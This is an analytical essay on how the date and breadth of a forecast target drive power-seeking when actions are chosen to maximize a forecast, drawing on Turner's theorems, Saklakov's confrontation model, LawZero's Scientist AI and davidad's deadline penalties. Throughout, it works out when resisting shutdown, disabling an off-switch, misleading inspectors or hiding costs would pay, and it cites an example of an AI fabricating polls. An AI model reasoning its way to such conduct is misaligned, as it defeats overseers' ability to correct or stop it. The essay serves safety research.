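# How the Time Horizon of a Forecast Target Affects Power-Seeking When Actions Are Chosen to Maximize the Forecast

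## Choosing actions by maximizing a forecast: the parts and the terms

A forecasting system can make decisions with little added to it. A user lists the available actions, gets a forecast of what would follow from each, and takes the action with the best forecast. Firms do something similar when they compare projected sales at several prices. AI safety researchers have discussed this method for years because it looks like a way to get useful decisions from a model that only predicts.

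The action the procedure picks depends on what it forecasts. A forecast of tomorrow's deliveries at a single depot and a forecast of the state of a world market in ten years can rank the same actions in opposite orders. Some researchers expect forecasts of distant, broad outcomes to favor actions that gather resources and stop other people from interfering. Others doubt this, or doubt that forecasting a nearer date avoids the problem.

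### The parts of the procedure

Picture the manager of a parcel depot deciding one evening what to do. The candidate actions are to run an overtime shift tonight, to sign a lease on the building next door, or to change nothing. The target, written Y, is the quantity to forecast and maximize, say the number of parcels this depot delivers tomorrow. The predictor takes each candidate a and returns a conditional forecast, which is the expected target if the manager takes a:

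F(a) = E[Y | do(a)]

The selection rule then takes the candidate with the highest forecast:

a* = argmax F(a)

If the target is a yes-or-no event, such as "the depot clears its backlog by Friday", F(a) is simply a probability.

The "do" comes from the study of causation. Writing do(a) means supposing that someone sets the action to a, regardless of what would normally lead to it. Depots run overtime before Christmas, when volumes are high anyway, so a predictor that instead averaged past days with overtime would attribute the holiday's effect to the overtime shift.

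The rule also maximizes exactly what Y measures. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a predictor of camera footage and a planner that always takes the action whose forecast shows the most happy humans. The planner could easily end up in a world where people only look happy on camera. Similarly, if Y counts barcode scans at the depot, a change that makes the scanners register every parcel twice correctly gets a very high forecast.

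### Four targets, and four things to keep apart

Four versions of the depot's target will serve throughout.

| | Near | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Parcels this depot delivers tomorrow | Parcels this depot delivers over the next ten years |
| **World-state** | Parcels delivered worldwide tomorrow | Parcels delivered worldwide in the tenth year from now |

The columns differ in the target's time horizon, which is how far ahead the outcomes that count toward it lie. A near target includes only outcomes soon after the action, while a distant one includes outcomes long after it. Distant targets can also differ in whether they include the years in between. The ten-year depot total includes every day from tomorrow on, whereas the tenth-year world figure includes only the tenth year, so a plan that wrecks nine years of deliveries to improve the tenth scores well on that figure.

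The rows differ in breadth. A world-state metric measures a broad condition of the world, which one depot can barely change by tomorrow. An overtime shift adds at most a few hundred parcels to a total in the hundreds of millions, and most of those parcels would have gone out through some other depot. The forecasts for all the candidate actions are therefore nearly equal. The selection rule has no minimum margin, so it still picks the action with the highest forecast, and small errors in the predictor may well determine which action that is. Over ten years, a depot could affect the metric more, for example by publishing its routing software or lobbying for a postal treaty. A local target would not count the wider effects of such actions.

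The procedure can choose a single action or a whole plan at once. With three options a night, a thirty-night plan has 3³⁰ versions, about 206 trillion, which is too many to evaluate, so a search method has to propose a shortlist. Plan length and horizon vary separately. A minute-by-minute schedule for tomorrow has many steps and a near target, while signing a lease can be a single step that the manager judges by its results in ten years.

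The setting people most often leave unstated is the continuation assumption, which is what the predictor assumes will be done after the action in question. The lease helps only if someone later fills the second building with vans and staff. If the predictor assumes that a cautious manager carries on as before, the building stands half empty and the forecast is poor. If it assumes that the same selection rule, with the same ten-year target, will make every later decision, the building fills up and the forecast is good. Each forecast is sound under its own assumption, though the lease and the question are the same. The assumption can decide how actions rank for a ten-year target, but it hardly matters for tomorrow's deliveries because there is so little time for anyone to do anything else.

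### Discounting and the effective horizon

A target need not have a hard deadline. It can count all future outcomes and give later ones less weight. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, applied once per step, so that an outcome t steps away has weight γᵗ. The total to maximize becomes

Y₀ + γY₁ + γ²Y₂ + γ³Y₃ + …

where Y₀ is tomorrow's deliveries, Y₁ the next day's, and so on. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which people call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100.

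Suppose the depot normally delivers 4,000 parcels a day. Overtime adds 300 tomorrow and nothing later. The lease distracts the staff and reduces deliveries by 100 parcels tomorrow, then adds 2,000 a day from the hundredth day after that. The table gives each action's gain over changing nothing.

| | Tomorrow only | γ = 0.9, daily | γ = 0.99, daily | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | +300 | +300 | +300 | +300 |
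| Lease | −100 | −99 | about +73,000 | about +7.1 million |

At γ = 0.9, a hundred days of discounting reduce the lease's total later benefit to about half a parcel. At γ = 0.99, that benefit far outweighs everything else. Changing γ therefore reverses the choice, even though the depot, the actions and the predictor stay the same.

Outcomes beyond the effective horizon still carry some weight. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 percent of the total weight and later steps carry the other 35 percent, so a large enough gain after step ten can still change which action is chosen. The effective horizon is counted in steps, so the time it covers depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 reaches about 100 days ahead if the depot decides daily and about four days if it decides hourly. An effective horizon of ten years with daily steps needs a γ of roughly 0.9997.

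Researchers call a system "myopic" if it gives no weight to anything after the current step or a short window. In the formula, this means γ = 0 or a hard cutoff.

### Power

Here, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, access or freedom from interference. For the depot, that might mean cash in reserve, the keys to the regional sorting hub, or a contract that prevents head office from closing the site. None of these gets a parcel delivered tomorrow, but each makes many later outcomes easier to achieve.

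Power-seeking means choosing actions that gain or keep power because power raises the expected score. A fairly exact test is to recompute the forecasts as if the extra power made no difference to the target. If the selection rule then picks a different action, the original choice was power-seeking. A manager who signs the lease for the sake of future capacity would choose differently under this test, so signing is power-seeking, though of an ordinary kind. If the manager signs because the new building has a better loading dock for tonight's vans, the choice stays the same and the extra capacity is a by-product. Whether power-seeking is dangerous depends on how much power is within reach and whom its holder can shut out. The next section covers theorems about when power raises the score.

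### A predictor without goals

The predictor might skew its forecasts to influence which action is chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a worked example in which a predictor scored on accuracy gets a higher score by misreporting, because the false report leads the decision-maker to choose a more predictable action. The most developed attempt to rule out such hidden motives is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio.

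*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor, Q, that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In its training data, measurements and proofs are recorded as facts, while most other text is recorded as something a particular person said. The aim is a model that explains what people say without learning to talk or scheme as they do.

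The second ingredient is consequence invariance, which means that the training process must not reward or select a version of Q for what its answers cause. Q can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes the forecast come true by throwing the game.

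The formal version uses symmetries, which are relabelings of future events that leave the past alone and preserve the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data come in. An invariant predictor must give matching answers to a question and its relabeled version. Bengio and colleagues work through the example of a number that moves one step left or right at a time, with odds that the published forecast can influence. Left and right are mirror images, so any pull that an invariant predictor exerts toward +5 on one side comes with an equal pull toward −5 on the other, and it cannot drive the number to +5 from every starting point. They note that this argument does not rule out a pull toward zero, because the mirror leaves zero in place. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will break it through ordinary mistakes.

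Bengio and colleagues use this to bound the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it, behind a filter that withholds risky answers, raises the odds of some specified harm too far above what they would be if it gave no answers. The probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, since a serious harm would take many coordinated errors and no training signal points toward those errors. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

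Assume from here on that all of this works and that the forecasts are honest. For each candidate action, the depot's manager can now ask Q for the probability of the statement "more than 300 billion parcels will be delivered worldwide in the tenth year from now", then take the action with the highest probability. Q has no preference about parcels, but the selection rule around it ranks whole futures by parcel volume and picks whichever action leads to the top one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls a predictor myopic when it makes each output the best prediction available, without trying to make later predictions easier. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, uses the word in much the same way, for a training signal that depends only on the current query. A predictor that is myopic in this sense can still answer questions about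 the distant future, and the question determines the time horizon of the resulting choice.

LawZero's design leaves any agency to outer code, called the "scaffold", and Bengio and colleagues state that the whole system may be agentic even if Q is not. Their proof does not cover the safety of agents that people build on the Predictor, deliberate misuse, or groups of interacting Predictors. They add that many releases, each acceptable alone, could in principle combine to have a larger effect, which a developer has to check for separately.

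In a 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin raised a criticism he had once heard, which is almost exactly the procedure above: anyone could ask the oracle whether an action would achieve a goal and then choose the action with the highest probability. Bengio agreed that this produces a policy, and said that the next step in the research programme does something like it while keeping the safety guarantees. The question to the predictor would cover a safety goal as well as the user's goal. Developers would train the part that proposes actions together with the part that vetoes them, so that the proposals do not exploit the veto's mistakes. The July paper does not prove any results about that agent.

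The design usefully requires every selection step outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria, so the target's date and breadth would be written in code that a person can read. I think this is necessary for safety but not enough by itself.

An auditor who reads "world parcel volume, tenth year" in the scaffold still has to know how such a target affects which action is chosen. A veto on harmful actions helps in part. Bengio and colleagues list, among the harms a designer might specify, a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a set threshold. A filter for that harm would remove the most extreme candidates, but the selection rule would then take the highest-scoring action left, which may fall just under the threshold.

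### Is an oracle plus a loop an agent?

Readers of LawZero's work have argued over whether the predictor still lacks goals once someone uses it to choose actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier account of Scientist AI posted on the forum LessWrong, itself describes how someone can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continuing to give it the observations that follow each action.

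In the comments on the post, Raymond D objected that it distinguishes too sharply between agents and non-agents. A program that classifies chess moves by quality is a harmless classifier until someone labels its outputs "moves", even if nothing inside the program changes. Another commenter went further, arguing that acting on the system's advice in any way makes the system an agent.

The reply to that stronger claim was that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause a certain result even when people try to prevent it. Its outputs therefore have to change if people plan to respond differently. Truth, or something like it, determines an oracle's outputs, however people intend to use them, so acting on a true answer does not give the oracle this worrying property. The same commenter conceded that a scaffolded feedback loop around the oracle could produce dangerous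 agency, much as long-horizon reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) can, but thought a single request for a plan much less worrying. Ucar similarly argued on the Alignment Forum that a perfect oracle is not an agent, but that simple scaffolding could turn it into a highly agentic system.

Much of this dispute arises because one side is discussing the predictor alone and the other is discussing the predictor together with the selection rule. Suppose head office announces that it will cancel any new lease. The predictor's forecast for "sign the lease" falls, because the lease would now achieve nothing, and that is all that happens inside the predictor. The selection rule then picks the next-best way of raising volume, perhaps renting trailers for the yard, which needs no lease. The predictor alone fails the reply's proposed test for an agent, but the predictor and the rule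 together pass it, at least within the list of candidates, because their joint output changes to get around the obstacle.

The time horizon affects how far such a system will go to get around obstacles. One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought it common sense that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent as it measures outcomes over a longer period, as the feedback loop with the world gets tighter, and as more of the world lies between the model and the result. The commenter put systems trained on something like a company's stock price over several years at the top of that scale. This ranking concerns what training rewards, but a rule for selecting actions can maximize the forecast of the same long-range target even if the predictor's training never rewarded any outcome.

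## Why a distant target can make power worth having

Acquiring power, such as the extra capacity of the depot's second building, usually means a loss now that later gains make up for. A target that ends tomorrow includes only the loss, while one that ends in ten years also includes the gains, which can be thousands of times larger.

### When acquiring resources pays

Suppose a worker, human or machine, finishes one unit of output a day, and the target is the total finished by day T. The worker can start at once, or can spend ten days acquiring better equipment, producing nothing, and then finish three units a day. Starting at once yields T units, while acquiring the equipment first yields 3(T − 10), which is more when T exceeds 15.

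| Target date | Work at once | Acquire first |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Day 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Day 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Day 365 | 365 | 1,065 |

More generally, if acquiring equipment takes k idle days and multiplies output by m, it increases total output for any target date after day mk/(m − 1). Even a small improvement is therefore worth having when the date is distant. Equipment that takes ten idle days to acquire and raises output by only 10 percent makes up for the lost output by day 110. For equipment that triples output, cutting the idle period from ten days to one lowers the threshold from 15 days to a day and a half, so no fixed number of days counts as "near" for every system.

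Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, lists an adequate time horizon among the preconditions for an AI system to seek power in ways that could end in humans losing control. The system must care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to get power and then use it. If a system has ten minutes to finish a coding task, hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but it may not have time to do so. A system helping a company grow over five years is more likely to have time. *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues similarly that if no takeover will be feasible for at least six months, a system that pursues reward only within a shorter episode has no incentive to support one.

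*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly describes the incentive to change what people want in terms of opportunity cost. Time spent influencing someone may yield less reward in the short term, but a longer horizon leaves more time to make up the loss and makes slower kinds of influence possible. The converse is the basic case for deadlines, since a planner that looks only N steps ahead never puts effort into capabilities whose benefits come later than that, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out.

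A distant date can also justify acquiring repeatedly. Suppose the offer renews, so that ten more idle days always triple the current rate. Each time, the worker faces the original choice with the remaining days in place of T, and acquiring increases total output by the target date as long as more than 15 days remain. The best plan for a 365-day target therefore spends the first 350 days acquiring and produces nothing during that time. An overseer who checked in June would see only a growing stock of equipment. Real equipment will not triple output 35 times, so in practice the returns shrink and the acquiring stops sooner.

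Discounting makes the threshold less sharp. With γ = 0.9 and no end date, working at once scores 10 and acquiring first scores about 10.5. The effective horizon is ten days, the same length as the idle period. Acquiring first would score zero under a hard deadline on day 10, but it narrowly wins here because discounting still gives some weight to later days.

### When preventing interference pays

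Now suppose that the worker keeps the original rate of one unit a day, but each day brings a 1 percent chance that someone stops the work for good before that day's unit is finished. Five idle days, which carry no risk themselves, would remove the danger. Working on regardless yields an expected total of

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᵀ = 99(1 − 0.99ᵀ)

while removing the danger first yields T − 5. Prevention first wins at about T = 33, by 28 units to 27.9. At T = 365 it gives 360 units against about 96. The unprotected total can never pass 99 however distant the date, whereas the protected total grows by one unit every day.

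Reducing the risk delays this crossover less than proportionally. A later date adds both days on which a stop could come and output that a stop would destroy, so for small risks the expected loss grows roughly with the square of T. Cutting the daily risk tenfold, to 0.1 percent, only about triples the crossover date, to day 102. The crossover also depends on how long prevention takes. If prevention took no time, it would be the better choice at every date, including T = 1. A near target therefore discourages interference with overseers only when the interference reduces something that the target measures.

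Each kind of power also makes the other more valuable. The next table combines the examples. It assumes that the 1 percent risk continues during the ten days of acquiring unless the worker has already removed it.

| Expected output by | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at once | 9.5 | 25.8 | 96 |
| Prevent, then work | 5 | 25 | 360 |
| Acquire, then work | 0 | 49 | 261 |
| Prevent, acquire, then work | 0 | 45 | 1,050 |

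The selection rule leads to no power-seeking with the ten-day target, to acquiring the new equipment with the thirty-day target, and to acquiring both the equipment and protection with the one-year target. Over a year, preventing a stop adds about 264 units for a worker with the old equipment and 789 for one who also acquires the new equipment. A system with more resources loses more when it is stopped, so preventing a stop raises its forecast more.

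A loss lowers the total by the same amount whether a flood or an order from head office causes it, so repairing the roof and misleading an inspector are worth the same if they prevent the same loss. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) quotes a warning from Cohen and colleagues that long-term planning agents could "deceive humans and thwart human control" to achieve their goals. The same calculation also supports ordinary good management. A rule with a long enough horizon can favor closing the depot for a day to install a sorter that makes up for the lost day within a week. It can equally favor closing the depot for a day to head off an order that would do as much damage to the total within the week, because the target alone gives no reason to make the first investment and refuse the second.

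A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, as described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), concerns an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or lower the chance that anyone presses it. Under certain conditions, the agent reliably prevents pressing if it prefers what it predicts will happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers the pressed outcome. One condition is that the agent does not care about the act of interfering with the button in itself. The bare selection rule meets this condition because its target counts only parcels. Whether the rule favors either outcome then depends on the target date. If the button could only be pressed next week, pressing it would change the ten-year total but not tomorrow's deliveries.

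However, stopping the manager does not always lower the total. If the continuation assumption is that head office would replace the manager with someone equally good, the depot would still deliver as many parcels, so preventing the replacement gains nothing. The incentive to prevent a replacement is strongest when the predictor expects the successor to pursue the target less well or to drop it.

### The confrontation model

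In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates how much reward an AI system would give up to remove human control when the future has no end date. The system earns a reward r at every step. While humans remain in control, there is a probability p at each step that they shut the system down for good, after which it earns nothing. The system can instead "confront" them, for instance by disabling the off-switch. Confronting subtracts C from its total reward once and forfeits the reward for that step, but the system then earns r at every later step with no risk of shutdown.

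The values of the two policies are

V(cooperate) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

V(confront) = γr / (1 − γ) − C

and the incentive to confront, Δ, is the second minus the first:

Δ = γr / (1 − γ) − C − r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

In the first formula, the chance of surviving each step acts as an extra discount on future reward. With r = 1, a 1 percent stopping chance and γ = 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50.3 and confronting is worth 99 before subtracting its penalty. Confronting is therefore better whenever its penalty is less than about 48.7 steps of reward. With γ = 0.9, the values are 9.2 and 9, so confronting is worse at this stopping chance even with no penalty, because the one step of reward lost by acting is worth more than the protection gained.

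Raising the stopping chance to 10 percent makes confronting now the better choice at γ = 0.9 if it loses less than about 3.7 steps. If it loses nothing, Saklakov finds that the break-even discount factor is (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). The break-even effective horizon is then 1 + 1/√p steps, which is 11 steps when p is 1 percent and 101 steps when p is 0.01 percent. As in the five-day example, a hundredfold drop in the risk lengthens the horizon needed only about tenfold.

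Longer horizons also weaken any fixed deterrent. Saklakov represents an aligned system as one for which C is enormous, because its reward function heavily penalizes harming people or seizing control. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 is enough to deter confrontation. At γ = 0.9997, which gives an effective horizon of about nine years with daily steps, the penalty must exceed about 3,200. A penalty that works in tests over a short horizon could therefore be far too small for the same system with a distant target.

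The model rests on strong assumptions, and most of them favor confrontation. It assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown instead, then with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent stopping chance, even an attempt that required giving up no reward would need better than a 51 percent chance of success. The system gives up a fixed amount of reward only once, so it never has to keep fighting. It also earns as much after the takeover as before, which would be surprising at a depot whose drivers had just watched the takeover. The future is endless, so the protected reward never runs out. The stopping chance also stays the same however the system behaves, which leaves out any trust it might earn by cooperating.

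Because nothing in the model changes over time, waiting brings no advantage, and the best policy is to confront immediately or never. Saklakov notes that this could change if the system grew more capable and its chances improved with delay. The model is most useful for showing how the balance changes with γ. The figure of 48.7 applies only to a system that can take control for certain in a single step.

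### Power when nobody knows the target

Both examples and the confrontation model start from a known source of reward. AI researchers have also asked whether power would help a system whose goal they cannot predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) gave the first formal theory of when this holds for optimal behavior.

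They work with Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest discounted total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

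where V* is the best discounted total available from s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E averages over a range of reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the system can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

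The theorems are about what "most" reward functions favor. "Most" is defined by taking any reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favor each action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man who can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and staying alive is best in four. Staying alive is favored more often because two of the three outcomes require it, not because Pac-Man values life.

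Turner and colleagues prove different results for different discount factors:

| What most reward functions favor | Discount factor | What the environment must have |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping more options open | Every γ from 0 to 1 | One action's possible futures include a relabeled copy of the other's, matching step by step |
| Ending up in larger sets of long-run outcomes, and so avoiding shutdown | γ = 1 | A relabeled copy among the long-run outcomes only |
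| Accumulating resources at others' expense | γ close to 1 | Conjecture, with no proof |

The first result holds at every γ because it depends on the structure of the options. If going right offers everything that going left offers, at the same times, plus something extra, the extra can only count in favor of going right. Turner and colleagues say the required symmetry is hard to satisfy. Real choices seldom match step by step, and acquiring equipment does not, because it starts with ten idle days.

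At γ = 1, optimal policies maximize average reward over an endless future, so a finite delay doesn't change the average, whether it lasts ten days or ten years. The shutdown result depends on this weight on the distant future, which is why it covers many more environments than the first result. One is the full Pac-Man game, where the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by avoiding the ghost. The measure of power changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also gains it at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the link between what is optimal at γ = 1 and what is optimal just below it.

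The theorem holds for every γ, but at the other extreme, γ = 0, it can hold only as a tie. In the main example, the system stands at a fork, with one state immediately to the left, one immediately to the right, and more options further along on the right. When γ = 0, only the next state counts, so the extra options on the right make no difference. If the rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution, left and right are then equally likely to be optimal.

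Turner and Tadepalli find a tilt toward the larger set of options even in a chooser that looks one step ahead. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they compare pressing down with four other opening moves. For every reward function that makes down the best first move, four rearranged versions make one of the others best. This tilt is hardly power-seeking, though, because the counting argument requires only that one side have more options within the horizon. A longer horizon matters because more of the options that power provides are then counted.

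Their paper also drops the assumption of optimal behavior. It requires only that a decision procedure be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. This excludes a procedure that always makes the same choice. Choosing actions by maximizing a forecast easily qualifies, since the user can change the target and the rule will then choose actions that maximize the new forecast.

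The theorems do not establish that nearly every goal leads to power-seeking. Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that optimal policies avoid shutdown for all reward functions except a set with probability zero. Their result is weaker, and in the simplified Pac-Man example, a third of the reward assignments favor immediate death. Turner and colleagues also give a case in which the action that leads to more power is usually not optimal. That action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. The first action can still lead to every ending available through the second, but by a longer route.

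They also caution that their results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments and do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. In practice, designers do not pick reward functions by shuffling them. Philosophers have raised further objections. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the step from power being useful for a goal to an agent pursuing it, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the available options often cannot be ranked by power.

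These limits matter less when someone has specified the target. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires a period of continued operation, shutdown before that period ends makes the goal less likely to be achieved, whatever is true of goals in general. This argument doesn't require counting reward functions. For a ten-year parcel target, one can ask the predictor how many parcels the depot will deliver if the manager blocks a closure and how many if the manager does not. If blocking is on the list of candidates and has the higher forecast, the selection rule picks it.

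### Distance and breadth

The breadth of a target affects the value of power separately from its date, because more kinds of resources can raise a broader target. The depot's total over the next ten years is distant enough to give resources time to raise it, but it is local. More vans, trained staff and a cash reserve would all help until the depot could handle every parcel in its district, and a container port on another continent would then add almost nothing. The number of parcels delivered worldwide in the tenth year has no limit so easily reached. Ports, routing software, fuel supplies and votes in a parliament could all increase it.

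A local target can still strongly reward protection. Suppose that at the start of each year there is a 5 percent chance that head office closes the depot for good. At 4,000 parcels a day, the depot would deliver 14.6 million parcels in ten years if it stayed open. With the risk of closure, the expected total is about 11.1 million. A plan that made closure impossible could deliver nearly 3.5 million fewer parcels than the full 14.6 million and still have the higher forecast. The plan might be to sign a long lease, but it could also be to hide the depot's costs from head office, or to make the district so dependent on the depot that nobody dares to close it.

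*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar case in which an AI system helping with urban planning settles on one layout for every neighborhood. The system persuades the planners to adopt it, fabricates polls that show public support, and hides negative feedback. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree if they knew better. Its goal is long-term and concerns one city, and the people it disempowers are the ones who could stop construction there.

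A broader target can even make the depot less worth protecting. If the depot closes, most of its parcels go out through other depots, and the world total for the tenth year barely changes. To influence that total, a system needs continued control over something that shifts deliveries on a large scale, such as the routing software or the treaty negotiations. A system maximizing the total might readily give up the building but strongly resist losing access to the software.

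When the target is broad and the date is near, the resources a system already controls matter far more than those it could still acquire. A system that runs a single depot can barely affect tomorrow's world total, but one that already runs a fifth of the world's sorting hubs can change it considerably tonight, and would lose much of that influence if someone cut off its access before morning.

Many familiar examples of dangerous goals are both broad and distant, such as a firm's share of a world market in ten years. Narrowing that target to the firm's sales in one town would remove most of the reason to gather resources around the world, but the firm would still have reason to protect itself from closure for ten years. Moving the date to tomorrow would remove most of the reason to acquire anything new, if acquiring it takes more than a day.

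## The case for near deadlines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why a machine might stop people from switching it off with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The strength of this argument depends on when the coffee is due. If the target is coffee fetched today, a robot that someone switches off tonight scores as well as one that runs for another century. Supporters of near deadlines conclude that setting one removes most of the reason to gain power, because most kinds of power take too long to acquire and use before the deadline.

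The AI researcher davidad was "pretty confident" of a version of this view in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 draft plan he has since largely replaced. His version, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, holds that developers can put time limits into reinforcement learning so that even a high-performing agent avoids lock-in, meaning that it does not set events on a course people cannot later undo. He has also worked out a reward scheme with such a limit.

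### Rewards that depend on the date

Most formal models of power-seeking give a state the same reward no matter when the system reaches it, and multiply that reward by a constant γ for each step of delay. These models therefore assume an endless future. Keeping γ constant is well justified because, if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, any other pattern of weights makes a system reverse its plans as time passes, which others can exploit.

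Davidad's scheme avoids this restriction by giving the system a clock. The reward Rₜ(s, a) can then depend on the date t as well as the state s and action a, and it can be zero after a deadline. Plans stay consistent because Friday's parcels count the same on Monday as on Thursday. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead defines a planner whose window moves with the present. This planner always looks N steps ahead and never stops running, so each day it starts to consider one more future day. Whether such a window stays short in practice is a separate dispute.

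With a fixed deadline T, the value Q of an action comes from a recursion:

Qₜ(s, a) = Rₜ(s, a) + E[max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)], with Q = 0 at time T

With a finite deadline, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The infinite-horizon version multiplies the second term by a discount factor γ and has no last step, so each state's value includes discounted expected rewards from all later steps. The finite version is calculated backward from the deadline, where a fleet of vans and an empty yard are both worth zero. One step before the deadline, the vans matter only if they can deliver something in that step.

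In forecast maximization, the target Y is a quantity at time T, or a total up to T, and the predictor returns E[Y | do(a)] as before. The "max" in the recursion corresponds to the assumption that the best action for the same target will be taken at every remaining step. Two actions whose effects differ only after T get the same forecast.

When actions tie in this way, the selection rule favors neither seizing the regional sorting hub nor giving up control of it afterward. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), suggests that systems with short-term aims are more likely to give up power once they are done with it. Under a strict selection rule, whether they do depends on how the rule breaks ties.

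### A penalty for still running

To turn indifference into a reason to stop, davidad adds a second stage to the reward. Suppose that the reward at each step before the deadline lies between a lowest value L and a highest value H. Just after the deadline, the system gets zero if it has shut down, and otherwise loses

K = C × T × (H − L)

where C is a number greater than 1. Since T × (H − L) is the most that anything the system does before the deadline could gain, the penalty is C times everything at stake in the task.

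The proof compares the best policy with one that is certain to shut down by the deadline. The latter earns at least T × L, even if it does the task as badly as possible. A policy that shuts down by the deadline with probability p earns at most T × H − (1 − p)K. If p is below 1 − 1/C, the expected penalty is greater than T × (H − L), so the policy earns less than T × L and cannot be the best. The best policy therefore shuts down by the deadline with probability at least 1 − 1/C, provided that some policy is certain to do so.

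Suppose a robot can fold up to one shirt a minute for ten minutes. With C = 100, the penalty for failing to stop in time is 1,000 shirts. If a plan has a 98 percent chance of stopping in time, its expected penalty is 20 shirts. The robot can fold at most 10, so the plan does worse than switching off immediately.

The deadline arrives whatever the system does, so the system cannot manipulate its timing. An off-switch is harder to design, because people decide when to press it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked, reportedly without success, for an agent that would neither prevent people from pressing its switch nor manipulate them into pressing it. A deadline does not solve that problem, because until it arrives the system still has the usual reasons to prevent an early stop, and it takes no instructions about when to finish.

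The manager would get the same effect from a forecast by subtracting K times the forecast probability that the system is still running just after T. A rule that makes one choice and then ends leaves nothing to shut down, so it doesn't need the extra term.

The scheme's proof applies to the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for realistic tasks. A network trained on time-limited rewards might instead learn a goal with no time limit, which would show up only in unfamiliar situations. Forecast maximization also avoids this problem, because the deadline is written into the selection rule's code and the predictor is assumed to be honest. The problem could still arise if developers use rewards to train whatever proposes the candidate plans.

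The forecast target needs a deadline even if the machine already has one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an interlock that halts an agent after a maximum number of steps, as a safeguard in case its human overseers become incapacitated. The agent's planning model leaves out the interlock, so the agent has no direct reason to resist it. But the agent then plans as if it will never stop, and it can start gathering resources on its first day for work it will never do. A planner that had a distant target and knew about the halt would have a reason to prevent it.

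### Ten minutes of laundry

Davidad illustrates the effect of a deadline with a system trained to fold laundry over ten minutes. If taking over the world needs at least a day, the system has no reason to begin, since it would lose folding time and gain nothing before the ten minutes are up.

A smaller kind of power could still be worth seeking. Suppose the system can protect itself from interruption in two minutes. That leaves eight of the ten minutes for folding, so the protection is worthwhile if the chance of an early shutdown is above 20 percent. This assumes that the system would lose the whole task in an early shutdown. If the shutdown were equally likely to come at any moment, the system would lose half the task on average, and the threshold would be 40 percent.

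With the simpler assumption, the threshold is the time needed for protection divided by the length of the task:

| Length of task | Chance of early shutdown above which two minutes of protection pays |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% |
| 1 hour | 3.3% |
| 1 day | 0.14% |
| 1 year | 0.0004% |

For an endless task there is no lower limit, so even a tiny chance of shutdown can be enough.

A deadline also weakens this incentive as the task goes on. With five minutes of laundry left, spending two minutes on protection is worthwhile only if the chance of early shutdown is at least 40 percent. With two minutes left, it is never worthwhile. If the system is going to secure itself, it will probably do so near the start, so overseers should watch most closely then.

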